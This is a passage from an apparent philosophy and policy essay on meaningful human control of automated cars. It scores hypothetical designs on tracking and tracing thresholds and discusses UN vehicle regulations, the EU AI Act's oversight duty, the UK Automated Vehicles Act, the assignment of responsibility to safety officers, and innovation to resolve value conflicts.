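Separate scores for the two sub-conditions would be misleading. Suppose design B's driver meets (a) at 78 per cent of moments and (b) at 90 per cent. Both scores are above 0.75, but the driver could meet (a) and (b) simultaneously at anywhere from 68 to 78 per cent of moments.

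A minimum below 1 allows moments when tracing fails, but the account does not require uninterrupted awareness, because responsibility can lead back to an earlier moment when the person did understand. It therefore matters how the failures are distributed among drivers. A score of 0.75 could mean that every driver passes at three-quarters of moments, or that three-quarters of drivers always pass and the rest never do. In the second case, a quarter of the cars have a driver who never understood enough, so there is no such earlier moment. A minimum for each driver would rule out the second case.

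### The UN rules on automated lane keeping

Regulators have already had to set minimums for both conditions. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods without driver input. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the amended version allows up to 130 km/h. Drivers may use these systems only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so the city car would not be allowed to drive itself on its intended streets.

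Several of the regulation's requirements protect tracking. The active system must follow the traffic rules of the country it is in, and it must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. The regulation also sets a minimum distance to the vehicle in front, which Lexploria gives as the car's speed multiplied by a minimum time gap. At 50 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds, for example, the car must stay almost 21 metres behind.

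Other requirements protect tracing. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and immediately shuts off anything on the car's own screens that is unrelated to driving. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as coming to a stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, except after a severe failure. The car must also store data that others can use to establish how the driver and the system interacted.

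Ten seconds is twice as long as the city car's driver has, although at 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in that time. It would be too short for the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, who needed about 26 seconds. The regulation allows for such drivers by requiring the car to minimise the risk itself if nobody responds. The 10 seconds give the driver an opportunity to take over, but they do not ensure that the driver understands the situation, which sub-condition (a) requires.

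Some experts doubt that a time limit can solve this problem. Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, report on a workshop with 11 participants from research, industry and government. The participants considered it unrealistic to expect drivers of conditionally automated cars, which correspond to design B, to intervene when necessary. They also found no clear legal guidance on how to assess meaningful human control. The workshop was small and collected informed opinions, not data on driver behaviour, but its conclusion fits the takeover times from the simulators.

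### When a driver is supposed to compensate

The UN has separate rules for assistance systems that a driver must supervise constantly, as in design A. According to the text on EUR-Lex, such a system may not fully comply with every country's traffic rules when it carries out a manoeuvre, but the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this".

This is better interpreted as counting the driver's corrections as part of tracking, as the city car's score does, than as letting tracing make up for poor tracking. The driver then has to make those corrections in practice, which a team can test. The same text warns that the better a system is, the more drivers tend to trust it and the less they supervise it over time, so "deemed" is a weak basis for a minimum threshold.

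### The 2026 rules on fully automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving. The draft's central requirement is that a system must perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). This sets a minimum for tracking but does not quantify it.

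According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely less on pass/fail criteria than on how a manufacturer manages safety, on a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and on monitoring after sale. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that auditors must examine the safety management system and that each car must record safety-relevant data. These duties support accountability because they make the manufacturer explain its system and give investigators evidence. They do not guarantee tracing, since a company could divide the work so that nobody meets both sub-conditions.

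AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) explains that the rules also cover cars with no person to fall back on. An EU regulation on EUR-Lex also exempts fully automated vehicles from its requirement to monitor driver availability. Design C would therefore not have to meet any such minimum for its passenger.

The sources give different dates for when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to take effect about a month after the vote, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July 2026. But in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the secretary of the UN working party that drafted the rules said January 2027. The forum adopted the same content under two international agreements, one of which lets a car approved in one member country be sold in the others without further checks. Under that agreement, the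 rules are Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). January 2027 is the more plausible date for Regulation 185, because Regulation 157, dated 24 June 2020, took effect on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020).

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it.

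This duty mainly protects sub-condition (a) and the operator's ability to prevent harm. The ability to stop the system can also protect tracking if the operator uses it to correct errors. Article 14 does not require the overseer to understand that others may hold them responsible, so it leaves (b) largely to other rules. It also sets almost no numerical levels. One exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

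The duty does not yet apply. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it in July 2026, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to cars. The Act leaves them to vehicle law, but requires the Commission to take the Act's oversight requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

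### No acceptable city car

The city car's team sets a minimum of 0.85 for tracking and 0.75 for tracing. The tracing scores still count only the operator.

| Design | Tracking (minimum 0.85) | Tracing (minimum 0.75) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: driver assistance | 0.80: fails | 0.95: passes | Unacceptable |
| B: automation with the driver on call | 0.90: passes | 0.70: fails | Unacceptable |
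| C: driverless car | 0.96: passes | 0.40: fails | Unacceptable |

Design A mishandles 200 of 1,000 difficult situations, but the minimum allows at most 150. Design B's driver fails to meet both sub-conditions at 30 of 100 moments, but the minimum allows at most 25. Design C is far below the tracing minimum. As long as these are the only feasible designs, the moral opportunity set is empty, and the team has four choices.

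The company can choose to deploy none of the cars. This respects both minimums, but people will still travel some other way. If most of them drive older cars that would score 0.70 for tracking, pedestrians may be worse off than if design A had replaced those cars. That is a reason to keep working on the design, but it does not show that A meets the company's obligations.

The team can lower one of the minimums. Lowering the tracking minimum to 0.80 would admit only design A, while lowering the tracing minimum to 0.70 would admit only design B. The team would in effect be choosing a design when it chose which minimum to lower, so it would need a reason for the new level that does not depend on which design it prefers.

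It can respecify tracing by replacing one defensible translation of the condition into requirements with another. For example, it could assess a designer or someone who deploys the car instead of the operator. Design C could benefit most from this change.

Finally, it can innovate by looking for a change to Design B that adds the 0.05 it still needs on tracing without losing more than 0.05 on tracking. Van de Poel's procedure puts this search before the final choice, and some philosophers regard innovation as a duty when existing options cannot meet every obligation.

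### How arbitrary are the levels?

The result does not depend on the team's exact minimums of 0.85 for tracking and 0.75 for tracing. No design is acceptable if the tracking minimum is above 0.80 and the tracing minimum is above 0.70. Two engineers who preferred tracking minimums of 0.82 and 0.90 could therefore disagree and still both reject all three cars. A team should work out this range before debating exact figures.

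An outside standard can also make a minimum less arbitrary. The team could test competent and careful drivers in ordinary cars on the same 1,000 situations. If the drivers handled 850 correctly, a minimum of 0.85 would have a basis that other people could check. If they handled 920, the minimum should rise to 0.92, and design B would fail on tracking as well.

Under this standard, someone still has to decide which drivers count as competent and careful. Under the draft UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine this level, and no single approach is presumed better than the others. Two manufacturers could therefore set different levels and both comply. An official threshold can also be too lenient or measure the wrong thing. Environmental groups objected that the refrigerant engineers' atmospheric threshold still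 allowed chemicals that contribute heavily to global warming. European speed assistance, as described earlier, can pass its test while missing many speed limit changes.

Tracing has no comparable outside standard. The driver of an ordinary car is an imperfect model, since that driver does not have to understand any automation. A team could ask road-safety experts, crash investigators and members of the public what an answerable driver must know, and publish the questions with the minimum. The resulting minimum of 0.75 would still be a judgement, but other people could challenge it.

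### Near misses

Van de Poel admits that satisficing sometimes seems to lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the team develops one car that scores 0.99 for tracking and 0.74 for tracing, and another that scores 0.85 and 0.75. A team that follows the method would accept the second car and reject the first. Yet the first would mishandle 140 fewer difficult situations in every 1,000, and its driver would fall short at only one more moment in every 100.

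Nobody can say to the nearest hundredth where a moral obligation begins, and a test of 1,000 moments cannot reliably distinguish 0.74 from 0.75. Rejecting the first car would be right if the minimum marked that exact point, because no improvement in tracking would then excuse the breach. The objection is strong against a team that treats its figures as exact, but much weaker against the idea that some designs are unacceptable whatever their other merits, as with Design C, whose tracing score of 0.40 is far too low by any reasonable standard.

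A team can deal with this by setting a margin around each minimum, for example from 0.72 to 0.78 for tracing. It would reject designs below the margin, accept designs above it, and test or improve those within it before deciding. The team would still reject a car at 0.719 for missing the margin by a thousandth, but a car at 0.72 would now get further work rather than approval for sale. If a car needs only a small improvement, the delay may be short.

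### Pressure to lower a minimum

A company that has spent years on design B will find a tracing minimum of 0.70 more attractive once it knows that B scores 0.70, but a minimum that is lowered until a design passes no longer excludes anything. The workshop participants in Calvert and Zgonnikov's paper feared that competition was already leading manufacturers to make premature claims about their systems.

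Lowering a threshold is sometimes legitimate. Van de Poel accepts that designers who find no acceptable option may ask whether their thresholds are too strict. The team might discover, for instance, that the examiners expected drivers to know the range of each sensor, which no driver needs to know to supervise the car. Regulators can also plan to relax a limit in stages. The UN described its original limit of 60 km/h for automated lane keeping as a first step, and when it later raised the limit to 130 km/h, it kept the requirement for roads without pedestrians.

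The team can make unjustified reductions harder by writing down each minimum and the reason for it before anyone sees the scores. People who do not gain from the launch should decide on later changes, and any change should apply to every design. If the question about sensor range was unfair to B's drivers, the examiners must remove it from the tests of A and C as well. B's score may then rise to 0.76, which passes without any change to the minimum, or stay at 0.70 because its drivers were failing the other questions too.

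## Assigning responsibility to people other than the operator

Correcting an unfair question might help design B, but the examiners would still be questioning drivers, and several philosophers would say that drivers are the wrong people to test. In their view, tracking and tracing conflict mainly because designers have translated tracing too narrowly, into requirements on the system's user. The remedy would be respecification, which here means translating tracing into different requirements.

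### A safe refrigerator with a flammable coolant

Van de Poel's main example of respecification also comes from the search for a replacement for CFCs. The more hydrogen atoms a refrigerant molecule contains, the sooner it breaks down in the atmosphere, but the more easily it burns. As long as engineers defined safety as "no flammable coolant", they had to reject some of the chemicals that were best for the climate. The industry therefore preferred HFC-134a, which does not burn but has a much stronger warming effect.

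Greenpeace then persuaded a manufacturer in the former East Germany to build a refrigerator with a flammable coolant, and the German certification body TÜV approved it as safe. Other manufacturers in Germany, and later elsewhere in Europe, switched to flammable coolants such as propane and isobutane. Safety now meant a low explosion risk for the whole appliance, which a well-designed refrigerator could achieve even with a flammable coolant.

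This change was legitimate because people want a refrigerator that will not explode in their kitchen, and banning flammable coolants was only one way to achieve this. The new requirement also passes van de Poel's adequacy test, since a refrigerator with a low explosion risk still counts as safe. If the manufacturers had redefined safety as having a clear warning label, they would also have removed the conflict, but the refrigerator would have been no safer.

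A requirement that the driver understand the car and answer for it may be like a ban on flammable coolant, in that each prescribes one way to reach a broader goal. Here the goal is to make sure that somebody suitable can answer for the car, and there may be other ways to do that.

### The argument for looking beyond the operator

The case for respecifying tracing has four steps:

1. Tracing requires at least one person, anywhere in the design or use of a system, who meets both sub-conditions.
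2. Designers, companies and regulators can be such persons.
3. A system can therefore satisfy tracing even if its operator understands little about it.
4. Greater autonomy can make a system respond better to the relevant human reasons, which improves tracking.

If this is right, more autonomy need not weaken tracing and may increase human control overall. Operators would still lose awareness as machines did more, but that loss would matter only in designs that rely on operators.

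In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, Umbrello (2021) applies the argument to weapons and distinguishes two levels of control. At the design level, engineers make the weapon respond to the right people's reasons and ensure that its behaviour can be traced to someone who understands it. At the operational level, the armed forces decide before an attack what the target is, which weapon to use and how much harm to civilians the law allows. Umbrello concludes that even a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement is not a problem in itself if people meet strict conditions at both levels, but does not recommend developing such weapons.

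For cars, Umbrello credits the argument to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. In one of their examples, a tired driver named John comes across a crash at night and wants to drive past. His car overrules him, pulls over and calls for help because the law requires people to assist. John has less direct control than he would in an ordinary car, but society has more, since the car responds to a more distal reason than his wish to get home.

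There is also a moral reason to look beyond the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a philosophical example in which a captain tells a man to choose one prisoner to be shot and threatens to shoot all of them if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility for the death leads back to the captain, who created the choice. Engineers who give a driver 5 seconds to rescue a situation have no such malice, but they have also decided which options the driver will have.

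### How close to the action must a person be?

Peter Asaro and others would reject the first step, at least for weapons. They believe meaningful human control requires an operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda disagrees and thinks NATO's targeting procedures, which govern how commanders plan an operation and choose the means, can provide enough control even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Commanders who follow the procedures will use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend. If they use it elsewhere, the harm traces back to their own culpable decision.

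Roorda's two cases do not cover a commander who follows every procedure and still misjudges the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control without being near the action in time or space, and that official roles help determine who is responsible. But given their doubts about what commanders understand, they do not expect current procedures to be enough.

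An ordinary air strike illustrates a different weakness in Asaro's position. In an example that Umbrello takes from Merel Ekelhof's research on military operations, a pilot bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Specialists have already confirmed the target, estimated the harm to civilians and chosen satellite-guided bombs. The pilot flies within range of the compound, and the onboard computer suggests when to release the bombs. The pilot agrees without having seen the target, and may not be able to see afterwards what the bombs hit.

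This pilot makes a decision shortly before the attack but knows much less about the attack than its planners. Requiring a human to decide at that point may therefore add little control. However, the example does not show that the planners have enough control, and it suits Umbrello's argument unusually well because a compound does not move. Umbrello accepts that planning may be insufficient for ground-based weapons, which meet changing situations within the area assigned to them. In those cases, Umbrello relies on better design and on the commander at the scene.

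A city street is more like the ground-based case, because a child can run into the road long after the company has finished planning. The people who did the planning can still answer for what the car does, but they cannot correct it in time, so the car must respond well to the child without help. The first step of the argument is therefore sound for design C only if its tracking is good enough without a person nearby.

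### Knowledge spread across an organisation

In the second step, companies and regulators can count as persons. Umbrello similarly describes the military as a "supraindividual agent" that can have meaningful human control. But the 2018 definition requires at least one human being, and both sub-conditions concern what that person understands. The step therefore holds only if it refers to particular people within these organisations.

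An organisation may not contain anyone suitable to hold responsible. In the earlier weapons case, the programmers lack a sense of responsibility and the commanders lack knowledge, so looking beyond the operator does not close the responsibility gap.

Either commanders or programmers could close the responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon's proposal to train commanders better and Alex Leveringhaus's proposal to make programmers aware of their moral responsibility. Training commanders seems the better solution, because they decide where the weapon goes. The stricter reading of tracing requires that somebody be able to prevent the harm, and a programmer who accepted responsibility but had no say in how the weapon is used could not do so.

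Large companies make this harder because they divide knowledge among many more people. One engineer may understand the cameras and another the brakes, while a supplier in another country made the maps. Sub-condition (a) requires understanding what the whole system can do, so these specialists may not meet it. But it does not require knowing every line of code. A test manager who has seen the car fail repeatedly in low sun may understand its abilities better than the engineer who wrote the camera software.

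Umbrello applies the same reasoning to smart homes, noting that a designer or help-desk worker may understand a device better than its owner does, though not always. A help-desk worker may know which lock fails in cold weather but probably does not expect to be blamed for a resulting burglary. Such an employee meets (a) but not (b), whereas many of the Tesla drivers accepted responsibility but did not always pay attention.

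For weapons, Umbrello proposes putting the people who plan operations on the design teams, so that the engineers learn how the armed forces will use the weapon and the planners learn what it cannot do. A car company could do the same with the staff who will run its service. This would make it more likely that at least one person understands both the car and their own role, but the company would still have to check that someone does.

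### Which reasons count

John's car is a good illustration of the fourth step, which concerns tracking, but it does not show that the tracing requirement is still met. If another vehicle hits John while he is helping at the roadside, somebody should be able to explain why the car made him stop there. The car's compliance with the duty to assist does not guarantee that anyone will be able to do so.

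Whether greater autonomy improves tracking also depends on what "human reasons" means. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes motivating reasons, which people act on, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an action. A robotaxi company may be motivated by fares to keep its cars moving. A child standing at the kerb is a normative reason to slow down, whether or not anyone at the company cares.

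Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control requires a system to track normative reasons, and that designing it to track the wrong kind of reasons is morally problematic. The kind of reason matters more when the relevant people work for a company. If tracking required a car to follow only its makers' motivating reasons, the car could satisfy that condition by driving aggressively for profit. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the car would fail the tracking condition, and so would the unlawfully used weapon that the 2018 paper counts as satisfying it.

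Veluwenkamp also identifies a difficulty with using tracking to work out who is responsible. On some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning they are the same for everyone. The child's safety would then be a reason for the engineer, the passenger and a stranger across the street alike. A car that slows for the child would be responding to everybody's reasons equally, so we could not use its behaviour to identify one of them as responsible. Veluwenkamp concludes that the tracking account is incompatible with such theories if tracking is to play an important part in assigning responsibility.

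A design team can use tracking to judge the car's behaviour and tracing to find the person responsible for it, without settling this dispute. But it should not infer that the regulator is responsible for a car merely because the car obeys the regulator's rules.

The relevant reasons may also fail to settle what a system should do. Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that this is a problem for tracing as well as tracking. Suppose a car can either wait behind a delivery van or carefully pass it, and neither option is clearly better. Somebody at the car company will have made one the default, perhaps without noticing there was a choice. That person cannot defend it as the only reasonable option, but they can explain why they chose it if the company has recorded who decided and why.

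### Respecified or merely weakened?

Van de Poel warns against new specifications of a value that seriously weaken it. A critic could say a company does this when it stops testing passengers, who do badly, and tests trained employees instead. One could reply that the definition of tracing never required the person tested to be the driver, so the city car's team can choose someone else without changing the definition.

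That reply is correct but incomplete, because an attentive driver can both answer for the car and correct it on the spot. If the team makes someone in an office answerable instead, it still has to decide who or what will correct the car on the road. In design C the car corrects itself, and the tracking score of 0.96 measures how well. Moving responsibility to the office would weaken the team's requirements if the car still needed someone at the wheel.

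Drivers have a strong motive to prevent a crash because they share the danger with the people around them. That motive may also be lost when an employee supervises cars from a desk, because the employee will not be hurt in a crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the people behind a system to be motivated as well as capable, so the company has to supply the motive in another way, such as through professional duties and legal penalties.

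The new specification must also apply to every design. The team could require that both sub-conditions be met by whoever the design relies on to supervise the car and deal with its limits. For designs A and B, this is still the driver. The company cannot raise B's score by appointing an employee in an office, because that employee cannot know whether B's driver is ready to take over. Design C requires nothing of its passenger, so under this rule the company's staff would have to meet both sub-conditions.

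### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The British Parliament has made a similar change in law. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, so Design A would not qualify. Each type of car that the government authorises must always have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for keeping the car able to drive safely and legally. The government may suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car breaks a traffic rule.

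If a journey has no one on board who is ready to drive, a licensed operator must oversee it. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Both the entity and the operator must be of good repute, financially sound and competent.

Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, this person does not commit an offence through the way it drives. If the car runs a red light, for instance, the police cannot prosecute the user-in-charge. The protection can continue after the person takes over, if the car has already caused the problem and the person then drives as well as a careful and competent driver would.

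The protection has limits:

- It ends if the car asks the person to take over and they have not done so by the deadline, although the person remains protected if the car then fails to deal safely with the situation.
- It does not cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge can still commit an offence.
- It does not cover unpaid tolls, or a badly parked car that the person chooses to leave.
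- It does not apply if the person deliberately tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it should not.

A person who relies on this protection in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. They would probably need the car's records to do so.

The Act protects drivers from legal blame for what the car did, but it does not guarantee tracing. The self-driving entity and the operator can both be companies. The regulations may require each to nominate an individual, who is responsible only for the information the company gives the government. The nominee must consent. If the company gives false safety information or withholds safety information, the nominee also commits the offence unless they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers who knowingly allow the offence are also liable. The possible prison sentence of up to 5 years gives these people a good reason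 to understand the safety information, but the Act does not require them to understand the car or to answer for how it drives.

The Act does give investigators ways to find out who knew what inside a company. They can require the company to produce a named employee, or anyone in a particular role, to answer questions, even if that person has no other connection with the UK. Prosecutors generally cannot use the answers against the person who gave them, which may make people more willing to explain what went wrong. The exceptions include prosecutions for giving false information.

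Little of this was in operation by late 2026. In July, much of the scheme still depended on further regulations, according to *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), an overview by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Most of the rules on permits for passenger services had been in force since 15 May. The government had opened a pilot scheme to applicants and expected the first passenger services later in the year. From 7 January 2027, companies may not advertise a car as "self-driving" or "autonomous" unless the government has approved it as able to drive itself, which should help drivers of cars like design A understand their role.

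The government cannot authorise any car under the Act until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The statement was still a draft on 10 September 2026, when the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*. Since only people in authorised cars can be users-in-charge, nobody could yet rely on the new protection. The Wikipedia article *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives late 2027 as the government's revised target for the full scheme, originally planned for 2026.

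Wilson's *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi* (2026) reported in September that Wayve and Uber had launched a supervised autonomous taxi service in London. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet started in Europe.

The committee's report also shows that public bodies can divide responsibility as companies do. The national government issues permits for driverless passenger services, but it needs consent from Transport for London, the city's transport authority, for services in London. If a service that both bodies had approved went badly wrong, each could blame the other. Transport for London has no say over test drives. The committee wants Transport for London to issue the permits instead of the national government.

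### Safety staff for the driverless car

Suppose the company that operates design C runs 60 cars and appoints 12 named, trained safety officers. Three are on duty at any time, and each is responsible for 20 cars. The officers decide which streets and weather the cars may drive in, check software updates before the cars receive them, and respond when a car reports a problem. They can also take cars off the road.

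To calculate the new tracing score, examiners pick a car and a moment at random and ask the officer responsible for that car the usual questions. The officers answer satisfactorily at 800 of 1,000 moments, so design C scores 0.80 for tracing, compared with 0.40 when the examiners questioned passengers.

| Design | Person assessed | Tracking (minimum 0.85) | Tracing (minimum 0.75) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
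| A: driver assistance | Driver | 0.80: fails | 0.95: passes | Unacceptable |
| B: automation with the driver on call | Driver | 0.90: passes | 0.70: fails | Unacceptable |
| C: driverless car | Safety officer on duty | 0.96: passes | 0.80: passes | Acceptable |

Design C has become acceptable because the company now employs people who understand the car and expect to answer for it. The car and the minimums have not changed. If the company had only listed names on an organisation chart, the score should have stayed at 0.40 or fallen.

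The new score is misleading unless the same officer meets both sub-conditions. Suppose the company let engineers answer the technical questions and managers the questions about responsibility. If the engineers met (a) at 95 per cent of moments and (b) at 30 per cent, and the managers did the reverse, the company could claim a score of 0.95. Yet no individual would meet both sub-conditions at more than 30 per cent of moments, which is the same problem as in the weapons case.

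How the 200 failed moments are spread among the officers also matters. If two of the 12 officers failed almost every time and the others almost always passed, the average would still be above 0.80, but whole shifts would have nobody suitable in charge. A minimum for each officer would prevent this. The company could enforce it more easily than a manufacturer could with thousands of private drivers, because it can retrain or reassign two employees.

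When the group of officers is small, one misunderstanding can affect the whole fleet. Suppose an update on Monday changes how the cars handle hidden crossings, and the officers do not hear about it until Friday. For four days, none of them fully understands any of the 60 cars. The examiners would miss this if they held all their tests the following week, so they need to test at different times throughout the year, including nights, shift changes and the days after updates.

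The officers' duties must be ones they can fulfil. An officer responsible for 20 cars is no better placed than design B's driver to prevent a last-second collision, so the company should not make the officer responsible for preventing one. The officer can answer for the decision to let the car drive on that street, provided they have had time to study the test results.

They also need the power to act on what they know. An officer who sees that fog is making the cars unreliable must be able to withdraw all 20 at once, even on the busiest evening of the year. If the officer first needs permission from a sales director who has never seen the test results, neither of them has both the power and the understanding, and the examiners should mark that moment as a failure.

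## New designs that remove or reduce the conflict

Safety officers made design C acceptable without any change to the car, but they cannot do the same for design B because its driver still has to be ready to take over. B falls 0.05 short of the tracing minimum, so the team needs a different design. Some philosophers hold that engineers in this position have a duty to look for one.

### A duty to innovate

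*Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel, 2012) sets out the argument. It uses Timur Kuran's term "moral overload" for situations in which the moral opportunity set is empty, as it was for the city car's first three designs when the examiners tested only operators.

People in this situation often choose the option that is best overall. The choice may be justified, but it still leaves an obligation unmet, which philosophers call a moral residue. If the company sold design A as the least bad car, a pedestrian injured because the car failed to notice them would still have a legitimate complaint. Kuran lists other responses, such as making up for the failure later. The company might pay for safer crossings elsewhere in the city, but that would not help the injured pedestrian.

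The residue gives people a reason to prevent such situations. The philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed a second-order duty, meaning a duty about our other duties: we ought to act so that, whenever we ought to do each of two things, we can do both. If O stands for "it ought to be the case that" and M for "it is feasible that", the principle is

O((O*A* ∧ O*B*) → M(*A* ∧ *B*)).

Whether someone can fulfil two obligations at once may depend on the available technology. Suppose a parent ought to attend the neighbours' housewarming party and also look after a baby, and no babysitter is free. In ancient Greece the parent would have had to neglect one duty, but a baby monitor now makes it possible to fulfil both. Under Marcus's principle, we should look for new technology that would make conflicting obligations compatible. Van den Hoven and colleagues consider this search part of an engineer's professional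 responsibility, though other people who develop technology share it.

The argument supports a duty to search for an invention, since nobody can promise to find one. People can also comply by avoiding situations that cause moral overload. For instance, a person can avoid making two promises that they cannot both keep, and a company can keep its cars off the street. The duty to innovate therefore applies most clearly if the company also has a duty to provide the car, or has already put design B on the road.

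### The barrier in the Eastern Scheldt

In 1953 the sea broke through many dikes in the Dutch province of Zeeland and killed more than 1,800 people. The government's plan to prevent another disaster included a dam to close off the Eastern Scheldt estuary. From the late 1960s environmentalists objected that the estuary would lose its salt water and tides, and fishermen feared for their industry. Opponents of the dam suggested raising the dikes around the estuary instead.

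The dam was the safest option but the worst for nature, while higher dikes were the best for nature but probably the least safe. In June 1972 a group of students from Delft and Wageningen proposed a barrier that would normally let the water through and close only when a flood threatened. The Netherlands later built such a barrier.

Van de Poel uses the barrier to show how innovation can ease a value conflict by expanding the set of feasible options towards ones that meet the minimums for both values. The barrier reduced the conflict without removing it, because it is not the best option on either value.

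People need protection from the sea mainly during storms, so the estuary can have its tides on all other days. The older plans had assumed that it must be either open or closed all the time. Strong opposition helped to show where a solution might lie, because environmental groups would not accept complete closure and the government's water agency would not accept having no dam. In design research, a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose because of their values is called a value dam, and one that several of them support is a value flow. Both sides supported a barrier that could open and close, which made it a value flow.

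Design B rests on a similar assumption, that either the car or the driver is in control at any given moment.

### Three strategies for mixed traffic, and a fourth

The problem of control arises on a larger scale in cities because automated cars share the streets with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids distinguish three strategies for making this mixed traffic safe.

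In the first design, cars imitate people. A car might go slightly over the speed limit when the surrounding traffic does, or edge forward at a crossing to discourage pedestrians who rely on it to stop. This would make the car easier for other people to predict, but its designers would in effect be legalising common offences, which is a decision for elected lawmakers. The car might also be unable to tell a justified exception from a bad habit, whereas a human driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a collision can explain the decision to a judge.

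The second strategy makes people adapt to automated cars. Governments could require speed limiters and alcohol locks, or even wearable devices that buzz when a pedestrian is about to step into danger. Automated cars could then follow the rules strictly. But people would lose some freedom and privacy, and it seems unfair to ask this of pedestrians, who did not choose to have automated cars around them.

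The third strategy leaves drivers in operational control at difficult moments. This provides an obvious person to hold responsible, but taking over is risky. A manufacturer can also use its contracts to blame drivers for failing in duties they could hardly fulfil. Drivers also lose much of the free time that automation was supposed to give them.

The first strategy weakens tracking, because the car responds less well to traffic law. The third weakens tracing if the driver is unprepared. The second may do well on both conditions, but it burdens pedestrians in a way that the city car's two scores would not measure.

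The philosophers who devised the proximity scale of reasons and a transport researcher propose a fourth strategy, designing for meaningful human control. They ask who should control which part of the traffic, when and in what sense. In their example of a zebra crossing, they rank the people involved in four levels, with pedestrians and cyclists at the bottom, then car users, then car designers, and the road authority at the top. The system gives priority to the lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those of all the levels above it.

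If a pedestrian crosses lawfully, the car stops. A driver who wants to keep going no longer controls the car, because that conflicts with the law. If a pedestrian stands on the crossing just to hold up traffic, priority passes to the car's user, who may honk or steer carefully around the person. The car must still not hit the pedestrian, because safety is one of the road authority's reasons.

Like the barrier, this scheme makes control depend on circumstances. It shows that some of the drawbacks of the three strategies come from applying a single strategy all the time. Lawful pedestrians do not need a device that buzzes, and drivers who respect those pedestrians can keep some choice about how they drive.

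The scenario shows much less about tracing. Its inventors say that the system should never respond to people who lack the necessary knowledge and awareness, but they leave open whether pedestrians have either. They suggest educating pedestrians to deal with automated traffic, which brings back part of the second strategy. The third strategy also returns when a blocked car leaves the decision to a user who may have been reading. The car must also distinguish people who obstruct traffic on purpose from those who are confused or have dropped their keys. The inventors hope that clever road design can help with this.

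They also allow some speeding, to preserve freedom, where it is less of a risk to safety. This comes close to the first strategy, which they had criticised for letting designers excuse offences. They accept that some drawbacks will remain and describe the example as sketchy. It is a plausible proposal for reducing trade-offs, but it contains no measurements and so does not show how much it would reduce them.

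### Restricting where the car drives

The separate lanes discussed earlier would help both tracking and tracing, because the car would meet fewer kinds of situation. But a lane costs money and takes up street space, and if the city fences it off, pedestrians lose time. If the fence has a crossing every 300 metres, someone who lives halfway between two crossings has to walk an extra 300 metres to visit a neighbour across the street, which takes almost 4 minutes.

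A restriction that applies only to the car places no burden on pedestrians. Engineers already specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, in which the automation should be able to work. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes a moral operational design domain, which also covers where and how people ought to use the system. Its example is a hammer, which someone can use as a weapon but ought to use only for nails. Similarly, the city car's sensors might work well outside a primary school at half past eight in the morning, but the team could still decide that a car that mishandles one in ten difficult situations ought not to drive itself there.

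The team has to state this domain explicitly and then build limits into the car. One such limit is a geofence, software that prevents the automated mode from working outside a boundary on a map. Aircraft have a related safeguard called envelope protection, which stops pilots from commanding the aircraft beyond its operating limits. A geofence could have stopped George McGee from switching on Autopilot where Tesla's instructions did not allow it.

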